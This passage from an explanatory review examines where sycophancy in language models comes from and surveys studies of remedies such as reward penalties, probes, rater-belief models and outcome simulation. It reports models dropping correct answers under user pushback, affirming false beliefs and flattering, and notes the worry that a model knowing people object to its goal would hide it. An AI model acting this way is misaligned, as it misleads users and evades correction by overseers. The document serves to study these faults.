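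The results were quite different when the user objected to an answer. After "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models abandoned at most 20% of their answers, except on one model's least certain items. The released models gave up more than half of their correct answers on the items where they were least certain. When the user named an alternative, trained models adopted it in 61% to 100% of cases, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence was in the original prompt. Several of them gave up their most certain answers almost as readily as their least certain ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, since a model weighing evidence would take its own confidence into account. The tendency was already present after SFT. The preference stage reduced it in Tülu 3, while every stage increased it in OLMo 2.

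Yao and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers were each right about the behaviour they had measured. Perez and Wei looked at opinions in the prompt and found sycophancy in base models. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) puts models under pressure for five turns and reports that alignment training made them yield more. The suggestion explains a good deal, but not why Anthropic's and OpenAI's base models differed on the same opinion questions. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, base models also gave up correct answers more often than the models trained from them, perhaps because the rebuttals included reasons and citations. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse, that base models generally give in much less to hints and other misleading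 cues and that alignment training largely creates the weakness.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that sycophancy is several behaviours. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise, and could strengthen or weaken each one without much affecting the others. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations of social pressure. A classifier given only the text of the replies told the modes apart 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal states separated them completely from the fourteenth layer on.

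One average sycophancy score is therefore a poor test of the rater-error account. Raters who enjoy compliments may increase a model's praise without changing how often it abandons a correct answer to a sum. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticises current research for not evaluating how people perceive it, although the rater-error account needs evidence about that perception.

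### Where else the flattery could come from

Perez and colleagues explained sycophancy as imitation. Like-minded people often answer one another online, so a good predictor of text will continue a stated opinion with agreement. If so, base models should be sycophantic, larger ones should be more so, and the behaviour should depend heavily on the form of the prompt. This explanation fits the PaLM and Anthropic results and the deference that Yao and colleagues found in every base model. It fits the results from OpenAI's base models badly, unless those models were trained on very different text. It also does not explain why models start to abandon answers in conversation only after pretraining, or why some forms of sycophancy rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

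Another possibility is that models learn how an assistant behaves. Assistants in the training text are polite, apologise quickly and rarely contradict a customer, so a model that learns the role also learns these habits. We would then expect a jump wherever training first introduces the role, even if nobody rates the model's answers. This fits OLMo 3's jump when instruction data was introduced, Apertus's rise at SFT, and the leap in affirmation at SFT in all three of Yang and colleagues' models. However, the role alone is not enough. When Yao and colleagues placed base models in the chat format of their trained descendants, the format neither created nor removed the behaviour. Apertus had also seen instruction-style text during pretraining without becoming noticeably more compliant.

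Human error could still cause sycophancy here, because the contractors who write example responses may be too accommodating themselves, and a model that imitates them copies the fault. Christiano's point about mimicry applies directly to this case. If sycophancy comes from the example responses rather than from comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula is not the cause, but human error still is.

A third explanation is that models learn sycophancy from the output of earlier assistants, which wrote many of the training examples for recent models. If so, a student model should resemble its teachers. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 versions of OLMo 3 on preference pairs from different teachers. Students became more sycophantic as the ratio of the preferred teacher's sycophancy to the rejected teacher's increased, and this ratio accounted for about three quarters of the variation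 among students. When the large Qwen model wrote the preferred responses and the tiny model wrote the rejected ones, the student gave in 35% of the time. Swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%.

No rater could have caught this increase in sycophancy by reading the data. Only 4% of the roughly 260,000 examples had more than one turn. In only 11 did a user correct a fact, and the assistant did not wrongly back down in any of them. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone produced less than half the increase, so the student was learning the difference between its two teachers, including parts not visible in any single example. Larger and more capable models tended to give in more, so a rule that prefers the better response can also increase sycophancy.

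This explanation cannot apply to the models of 2022, because Perez's models and PaLM came before chatbot output filled the web. For newer models, it complicates every comparison between training stages. If ratings made the early assistants sycophantic, and later base models and SFT data absorbed those assistants' replies, then a new model would be sycophantic before its preference stage even though human raters were the original source. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. As a preliminary check, they measured how strongly a public set of human preferences activated their models' internal direction for sycophancy, and found that it did so less than both the SFT and the preference data. This is only mild evidence against raters as the source, because the measure is not causal and one dataset cannot represent what the earlier companies collected.

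The rival explanations of sycophancy do not rule out rater error. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* takes the starting policy as given and analyzes only how optimization changes it, so a model can learn sycophancy from its training text and raters can then make it worse.

### What the model knows and what it is trained for

A model may flatter users because it lacks the relevant knowledge or despite having it, and the two cases need different explanations. Dragan said in her 2024 talk that around 2015 she feared a robot told to clean a room would sweep away a carefully built house of cards, because it would have no idea that people cared about it. Gemini, Google's language model, can now recognise that people would care. She now worries that a model may fully understand that people would object, but "that's not the optimization target we give it".

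Sycophancy provides the simplest examples. Wei and colleagues found that models agreed with false sums when the user did, even though the models could recognize the sums as wrong. Sharma and colleagues chose 15 famous poems whose authors each assistant could name when asked, then had users credit the poems to someone else. When a user attributed John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, an assistant would discuss it as Plath's work. In the same study, a hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy by as much as 27%, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged it.

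A correct first answer doesn't always mean the model knew it. If a model barely prefers the right option, a user's disagreement is some evidence against it, and changing the answer may be reasonable. Sharma and colleagues grant that how far a model should defer is a subtle question. There is better evidence of sycophancy when a model gives up an answer it held firmly after an objection that contains no argument, as several of the models tested by Yao and colleagues did.

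Christiano's 2018 objection was that even a perfect predictor of human behaviour lacks a model of human mistakes. But language models learn from text in which people constantly discuss mistakes. They have absorbed much of what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, for instance that a person who asks who wrote a poem wants the right name. For questions of fact, such assumptions are nearly all the error model one needs. They let us infer that most of the 70% who prefer a false confirmation do not want to be told something false. So the claim that nobody has a usable model of human error is weaker today than in 2018, at least for errors of this kind.

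The remaining problem is the training signal. A comparison records which response the rater chose, but not any information the model has that the choice was a mistake. Claude 2's reward model chose more truthful responses once the user had asked for the truth, which illustrates how accessible that information can be.

Using a knowledgeable model as the judge does not by itself prevent sycophancy. GPT-4.1 judged half of OLMo 3's main preference pairs, and training on that half alone still made the student give in more often, though the increase was less than half of what the full dataset produced. This could happen without the judge making any factual mistakes, because it was asked which response was better, and the better responses tended to come from models that back down.

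The objection still mostly holds for personal matters. A model can predict what a columnist would advise the woman who quarrelled with her brother, what strangers on Reddit would say, and which reply she would rate highest. These predictions conflict, and making all of them well does not reveal which one expresses what the woman wants. Dragan thinks asking the model directly is promising, but she also showed why it isn't ready. She asked a model whether a system that must make people happy should merely make them think they are happy when really improving their lives is hard and costly. When she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, the model said no because the happiness would be fake, but when she asked for only a yes or no, it said yes.

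Dragan added a reason to think that a model that knows people would object to the goal it has learned is in one respect more dangerous than one that sincerely believes they want it pursued. The sincere model has no motive to hide what it is doing, so people can notice and correct it. The knowing model can only keep pursuing the goal on a large scale if people don't find out.

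## Attempts to correct for rater error

If sycophancy comes from raters' errors, correcting those errors should reduce it. It is less safe to infer from a reduction that rater error was the cause, because penalising agreement makes any model agree less, whatever made it sycophantic. Remedies that change what raters know, or what the learner assumes about them, therefore test the rater-error account better than remedies that change the model's behaviour directly.

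### The smallest penalty that stops amplification

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a correction from its own theorems. It looks for a policy that agrees with mistaken users no more often than the base policy does, and that otherwise stays as close as possible, in KL divergence, to what ordinary RLHF would produce. The sixth theorem proves that there is exactly one such policy. Developers could reach it by running ordinary RLHF with a corrected reward:

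corrected reward = r − λ × A

A is 1 if the response agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Prompts in which the user believes nothing false keep their original reward. The size of the penalty for a given prompt is

λ = max(0, (1/s) × ln(m_agree / m_correct))

where s is the optimization strength, m_agree is the average of e^(s·r) over the base policy's agreeing responses, and m_correct is the same average over its corrections. If the reward already favours correction in this sense, λ is zero and nothing changes.

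In the 70% example, every agreeing response scores 0.85 above every correction, so the penalty λ is 0.85 at any optimization strength, and agreement stays at the base policy's 20%. In the charming-responses example, 5% of agreeing responses score 3 and the rest score 0. The penalty there rises with optimization strength, from 0 at strength 1 to about 1.0 at strength 3 and about 1.4 at strength 5. A developer who set the penalty under weak optimization and then trained harder would have set it too low.

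The penalty also lowers all agreeing responses by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. At strength 3 it brings agreement in that example back to 20%, but nearly all the remaining agreeing responses are the charming ones, which made up only 5% of agreeing responses before training.

The formula uses the reward scores and a label for agreement, with no model of rater error. It cancels the 0.85 whether raters value agreement by that much or prefer correction by 0.5 and have a bias of 1.35 toward agreement. In the second case, the right correction is 1.35, which at strength 5 would reduce agreement to 2%, while the minimal penalty leaves it at 20%. The minimal penalty stops training from adding sycophancy but keeps whatever the base policy had, which could be most of the sycophancy in models like those Yang and colleagues followed.

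Calculating λ separately for every prompt takes too much compute at scale, and the individual values might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also describe a single λ that keeps agreement from rising on average over all prompts with false beliefs. Agreement can still differ widely between prompts. Suppose again that 35% of prompts have a gap of 0.85 towards agreement and the others have an equal gap towards correction. At strength 3, a single penalty of about 0.31 returns overall agreement to 20%, but the model would still agree with 56% of mistaken users on the first group of prompts and with fewer than 1% on the rest.

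The paper tested its theory of amplification on real reward models, but it did not test the penalty. According to the paper, reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector of agreement, because the penalty then acts directly on the quantity being measured, but the harder question is whether developers can do this without losing the other benefits of training on preferences.

### A detector inside the reward model

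Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had already tried a penalty of this form. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell sycophantic responses from others inside a reward model. They then subtracted the probe's score S from the reward:

new reward = R − λ × S

They chose λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same prompt, which kept the original reward dominant. They trained the probe on about 400 examples, and it classified 94% of the test examples correctly.

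Papadatos and Freedman first trained their probe on opinion questions from Perez and colleagues, where agreeing with the user counts as sycophantic. Training on those alone taught the probe to penalize any agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added questions with known answers, in which a user misjudges whether a film review is positive, and labelled a response sycophantic only if both the user and the assistant were wrong.

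The corrected reward was tested on comments about poems. A language model commented on each of 300 poems after the user said she liked it, disliked it, or gave no opinion. GPT-4 then judged whether the comment given after an opinion was more positive than the comment on the same poem without one. The measure of sycophancy was how much more often this happened when the user liked the poem than when she disliked it. With best-of-N sampling for N up to 32, this gap grew with N under the original reward model, UltraRM, and shrank under the corrected reward.

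This shows that developers can reduce a form of flattery they have identified, but not that the comments became better. A model that gave everybody the same lukewarm paragraph would also have no gap, and the probe's training examples presented neutral feedback as the right response to a user who likes or dislikes a poem. Papadatos and Freedman left measuring any loss of general performance to future work. They also point out that probes can be brittle, and that their method requires access to the reward model, which many developers keep private.

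Steering also acts on the model's internal activity, by adding or subtracting a direction while the model writes. According to Papadatos and Freedman, an earlier attempt by Rimsky and colleagues gave inconsistent results on two Llama 2 chat models. Subtracting the sycophancy direction reduced sycophancy as expected, but adding it sometimes reduced sycophancy too.

### Removing agreement also removes good agreement

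Penalizing sycophancy requires telling bad agreement apart from good agreement. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested this in five public reward models, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. For each model, they kept only questions on which it scored the known right answer highest when the user gave no opinion. Then they had the user suggest a wrong answer. The five models gave that wrong answer their highest score in 24% to 63% of cases. Not knowing the answers does not explain this, since the models had scored the right ones highest without the user's suggestion.

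The team then looked for the direction in each model's internal activity that separates responses that agree with the user from those that disagree, and removed it. They measured the effect on both harmful agreement and helpful agreement, where the reward model was wrong on its own and the user suggested the right answer. The table shows their results averaged over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Sides with a user who is wrong (before → after) | Follows a user who is right (before → after) |
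|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |

Helpful agreement fell more than harmful agreement in every model. The AllenAI model's helpful agreement fell by about two thirds, but it remained almost as likely to accept the user's mistakes. On school maths questions, the rate at which it accepted them rose from 76% to 89%.

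Part of the explanation is that Fein and colleagues' probe compared agreement with disagreement regardless of who was right, the mistake Papadatos and Freedman had found in their own first probe. But Fein and colleagues also checked whether a simple classifier could separate the two kinds of agreement in the reward models' final activity, and it could not do so cleanly in any model. They conclude that agreement overlaps with information the reward model needs.

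Vennemeyer and colleagues, by contrast, could adjust genuine and sycophantic agreement separately in the language models they studied. The two findings may not conflict, since those models write answers, whereas the other finding concerns models that compress a whole response into a single score and perhaps lose the distinction.

Other errors were much easier to correct. The same reward models penalised hedging. When a correct answer began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy in preferring it to a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Removing a single direction almost eliminated that loss and left average accuracy on a general benchmark unchanged at 70.1%. This error resembles the crowdworkers' preference for assertive answers in the regression by Sharma and colleagues, though nobody has shown that these models acquired it from human raters. Length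 bias was similarly easy to correct. On maths questions with 64 candidate answers each, removing the length direction raised best-of-N accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The difference matters for the 2018 objection. Long answers and hedging are recognisable from the response alone, but whether agreement is a mistake depends on whether the user is right, so correcting for it requires knowledge that the rater lacked or ignored.

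### Modelling what the rater believed

Building a better error model would answer the objection more directly. In Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, a rater sees a log with no output and has to guess whether the assistant stopped or failed and hid it. If developers knew what she guessed, they could interpret her score correctly.

The example's own numbers illustrate how this could work. The trusting rater thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent log hides a failure and values it at 0.4, and the suspicious rater puts the chance at 90% and values it at −4.4. For simplicity, suppose that developers can observe these values on a fixed scale. They then have two equations:

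0.9 × v_stop + 0.1 × v_hidden = 0.4

0.1 × v_stop + 0.9 × v_hidden = −4.4

The only solution is v_stop = 1 and v_hidden = −5, which are the true values. With either rater alone, there would be infinitely many solutions. The values can be recovered because the raters disagree, and standard RLHF treats that disagreement as noise.

The solution depends on developers knowing the raters' beliefs. If developers thought the trusting rater's figure was 30% when it was actually 10%, they would calculate a value of 2.8 for stopping, nearly three times the true value, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. An assistant trained on that value would stop in some cases where it should try the installation.

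In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Leon Lang and Patrick Forré give a general account of how a rater's beliefs and values produce her feedback, when that feedback determines her values, and what ambiguity remains when it doesn't. Because nobody will have an exact model of a rater's beliefs, they also define a weaker requirement, that the model "cover" the true one. A covering model is rich enough to express whatever the rater might believe and value, so a learner can use it without knowing her exact beliefs in advance. They propose building such models from large language models, whose internal representations might already include the features that people use when they judge an assistant.

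This is the remedy closest to what Christiano asked for, and so far it is only a theory and a proposal. It suits errors that come from false beliefs. If a rater approves an answer about antibiotics because she wrongly thinks it is true, her score would be sound if her belief were correct. A rater who knows that an answer is flattery and enjoys it anyway has no false belief to model. If she would regret her choice on reflection, the framework would need a further term for that, which would return the problem of modelling human mistakes to where it stood in 2018.

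### Estimating how reliable each rater is

Developers can also try to find out which raters to trust. A classic method, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979 for combining the judgments of several clinicians, estimates each person's error rates by comparing their answers with everyone else's. It starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the majority's, and scores each rater against them. It then makes a new guess that gives more weight to the raters who did well, and repeats until the estimates settle.

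The method works if raters' errors are independent, but if most raters share a bias, it can strengthen the bias's effect on the scores. Suppose eight out of ten raters usually prefer the answer that flatters the user and two prefer the correction. The method will tend to score flattering answers as better and treat the two dissenters as careless, so the final scores will favour flattery more than a plain average would. *Users as Annotators* has the same weakness because its filter is designed to detect inattention, not shared bias.

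Changing the rationality parameter β cannot correct a bias that raters share. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes letting β vary. If raters choose agreement 70% of the time, a learner that assumes β = 0.5 instead of 1 infers a reward gap of 1.69 instead of 0.85, because a noisier rater would need a stronger preference to choose agreement that often. A lower β for suspect comparisons does help when the reward model must also fit many better ones, because the model then follows the suspect ones less closely.

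Reliability estimates can detect a shared bias only if they use a standard from outside the raters, such as questions with known answers. Applying these estimates to other questions again requires Shah and colleagues' assumption that people err in the same way across similar tasks.

### Judging after the outcome

Developers can reduce a rater's ignorance instead of modelling it. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that ordinary feedback goes wrong because it depends on the rater's prediction of what will happen next, which the assistant's answer can influence. A shopper who is wrongly told that a television has the feature she wants gives a high rating, but she would give a lower one after unpacking it.

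Their remedy is to show evaluators a plausible outcome of the assistant's advice before asking them to judge it. The outcome can be simulated, and they find in a theoretical analysis that the method still helps when the simulation comes from the assistant's own model of the world. In tests on advice about products, restaurants and online courses, the method served users' interests substantially better than ordinary RLHF, both in simulated experiments and in evaluations with people.

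Showing evaluators the simulated consequences of a response is one of the clearest tests of the rater-error account, because it changes only what they know when judging. The resulting improvement supports the account for cases in which the user makes a prediction that the assistant can distort. OpenAI has similarly promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but simulation avoids the wait for real consequences.

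Outcomes can also mislead raters. Someone who takes antibiotics for a cold will recover within a week or so, as she would have without them, and may credit the drug. Judging afterwards would then confirm her mistake. In the quarrel with the brother, a rater who learns that "he stopped calling" still can't tell whether an apology would have prevented it. A simulated outcome can show that only if the simulator models people accurately, so the method moves part of the error model into the simulator.

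### Critiques written by models

A rater who can't find the flaws in a response may recognise them when they are pointed out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a language model to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote descriptions of those bugs, so the researchers had errors they knew were real.

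On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers 63% of the time, and the model caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training examples that human raters had marked as flawless, even though most of those tasks did not involve code.

The critics also reported bugs that did not exist, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The study measured how well people and models find errors, but it did not show that a policy trained on the improved judgments would behave better.

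Training a critic raises the same problem, because if people reward critiques that sound right, the critic can learn to produce complaints that are convincing whether or not they are correct. In programming, researchers can guard against this by inserting bugs themselves, so that they know what the critic should find. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) proposes having people judge critiques of critiques, on the hypothesis that each level is easier to judge than the one below it. Its experiments with people and models gave this some support.

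Sycophancy in personal advice is harder to critique than code because the critic has no inserted bug to point to. A critic could correctly point out that a reply took the user's side after hearing only the user's account, which is easy to miss. Whether the rater then marks the reply down depends on what the rater wants for the user.

### Training on synthetic data

Wei and colleagues tried to reduce sycophancy without any new human judgments. They fine-tuned their models on generated examples in which a user states an opinion about a claim known to be true or false, and the assistant answers correctly whatever the user thinks. They left out claims that the model could not judge correctly by itself, so that it would not learn to guess.

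According to Papadatos and Freedman, this lowered sycophancy by an average of 20% across four versions of Google's Flan-PaLM on survey questions about language research, but did not help on the philosophy and politics questions. If so, the models learned to ignore the user's opinion on one kind of question but not in general.

The result is weak evidence about where the sycophancy came from, because fine-tuning on counterexamples could remove a habit learned from internet text as easily as one learned from raters.

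Coirault (2026) reported in *IA : pourquoi les chatbots nous donnent-ils raison même quand nous avons tort ?*, an October article on the French technology site Clubic, that researchers had curbed a recurring fault of chatbots on their default settings, which is to call even a silly question excellent.

### Rules and model judges in place of raters

Developers can also replace some human comparisons with a language model's, sometimes giving the model written principles to follow. In the best-known version, Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), a model criticises and revises its own responses according to a list of principles, then compares responses by the same principles. Anthropic used the model's comparisons for harmlessness and kept human ones for helpfulness. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for such methods, because rule-based supervision need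 not inherit the annotators' biases.

A comparison of two reward models on 100 poems offers some support for this view. The UltraRM model that made comments on poems more sycophantic had learned from a mixture of human and machine preferences. Papadatos and Freedman ran the same test on Starling-RM, a reward model trained only on machine preferences, and found that best-of-N reduced sycophancy even without their penalty. They suggest that the absence of direct human bias may explain this. But Starling-RM was also about half the size and may have been too weak to learn to favor flattery, and the language model that supplied its training preferences itself tended to be sycophantic. Starling-LM, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning against Starling-RM, was also slightly more sycophantic than the model it started from.

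Model judges have their own biases. In the same study, GPT-4 compared pairs of comments on 20 poems and changed its verdict 17.5% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the pair. The rate rose to 27.5% when they asked it to reason first. Papadatos and Freedman dealt with this by asking twice, once in each order, and averaging the results.

They found another bias when they asked Llama 2 whether short film reviews were positive or negative. It was usually right and confident about positive reviews, but usually wrong or unsure about negative ones. They first suspected that it had picked up a human habit, either a preference for positive words or a tendency to favour the option mentioned last. Reversing the order of the options ruled out the preference for positive words.

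Reward models are also biased by the order in which answers are listed. In tests by Fein and colleagues, the oldest model favoured answers listed last and the four newer ones favoured answers listed first. If the models simply copied a human bias, their preferences should agree more often than this. Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour the writing style of particular language models. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1, but one reward model's scores correlated at 0.37 with how closely a text matched the style of a Qwen model. Human raters are unlikely to have such a preference.

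The biases of model judges are easier to measure than those of people, provided that developers think to measure them. Developers can ask a model the same question thousands of times, with and without the user's false belief, and measure how much the belief changes its verdict. The same experiment with people is slow and expensive, and a person remembers the first version of the question.

### Errors that nobody has named

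A penalty works only if someone notices and describes the error, someone builds a detector for it, and the detector keeps working while the policy trains against it. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the last condition is hard to meet. Users often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse a belief by what it emphasises, so any practical detector will make mistakes, and the policy may learn to exploit them.

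A small calculation shows how much a few misses can matter. Suppose a detector catches 95% of agreeing responses and developers penalise those so heavily that they disappear. The base policy agrees 20% of the time, so the detector misses agreeing responses that make up 1% of all output. If these still score 0.85 above corrections, training increases their share:

| Optimization strength | Agreement without a penalty | Agreement with a penalty and a detector that misses 5% |
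|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 3% |
| 3 | 76% | 14% |
| 5 | 95% | 47% |

The penalty helps at every strength, but at strength 5 the model still agrees with nearly half of all mistaken users. The detector flags none of these responses, because the remaining ones are the hardest to detect.

The 2018 objection most directly concerns the first condition, that someone names the error. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update but had no launch test for it. Fein and colleagues found biases towards order and model style in reward models whose developers had worked on the well-known length bias. Nobody had previously described order bias in reward models. Researchers have mostly named errors that somebody could see in the output. Errors that raters, developers and researchers all share would go unnamed.

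Removing one error can also make another more important. If agreement no longer earns a reward, training will push harder on other traits that still do, such as a confident tone. Fein and colleagues similarly describe corrections along a single direction as prone to "redirect rather than remove the bias", because faults in preference data tend to occur together.

### Is it enough to fix the worst errors?

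A developer can reply that a complete error model is unnecessary. Cars became much safer without a full theory of bad driving, and an assistant that no longer confirmed dangerous falsehoods would be a large improvement even if it still overused long words. Hong and colleagues' experiments modestly support this argument, since small errors in the human model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

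Fixing the worst errors is a reasonable strategy as long as developers limit optimization pressure, but a poorer one if they keep increasing it, because stronger training amplifies the bias that remains. Suppose the largest remaining bias is 0.1 and the base policy agrees 20% of the time. By the amplification formula, training at strength 3 raises agreement to only 25%, while training at strength 10 raises it to 40%.

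Experience with deployed models also supports the reply. *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit study by academic researchers, ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and two research assistants and a model graded each one. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that two other outside groups found improvements in later versions, in addition to the reductions OpenAI had published. The audit also found large differences between the chat interface and the programming interface that automated tests use, so a remedy that passes automated tests may not do as well with real users.

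These improvements show that companies can reduce an error once the public has identified it. They are weak evidence about errors the public has not identified, because the tests measured sycophancy.

### Correcting too far

A remedy can also leave the model disagreeing too much. Reward models have had a similar problem with length. Developers of newer models selected their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested the result by having reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a school maths problem. AllenAI's model chose correctly 81% of the time when the correct solution was short, but only 56% of the time when the same solution was written out at nearly three times the length. DeBERTa, the oldest model, still favoured length and did far better when the correct solution was long.

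The strength of a correction matters as much as its target. The same team tried to make reward models match stated confidence to correctness by removing the directions for low, medium and high confidence. At full strength, this raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.10 in another. At half strength, the second model's correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33.

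For agreement, the equivalent mistake is to penalise it without checking whether the user is right. Suppose the user is right, raters prefer a confirmation by 0.5, and the base policy is evenly split. At strength 3, a model trained in the ordinary way would confirm her belief 82% of the time. With a penalty of 0.85 on all agreement, it would contradict her 74% of the time. Anthropic's caveat about "wet blanket" responses in Claude Sonnet 5 is a milder sign of the same risk.

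Even warranted disagreement may achieve little. Researchers at the University of Michigan gave each of 482 American adults one of three personal dilemmas with no right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated, and had a chatbot agree or disagree with their choice. Agreement made people more confident, according to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?*, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. Participants whose choice the chatbot disagreed with were more likely to see it as machine-like and less interested in using a chatbot for similar conversations.

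An A/B test like the one OpenAI ran in April 2025 would count those last reactions against the corrected model.
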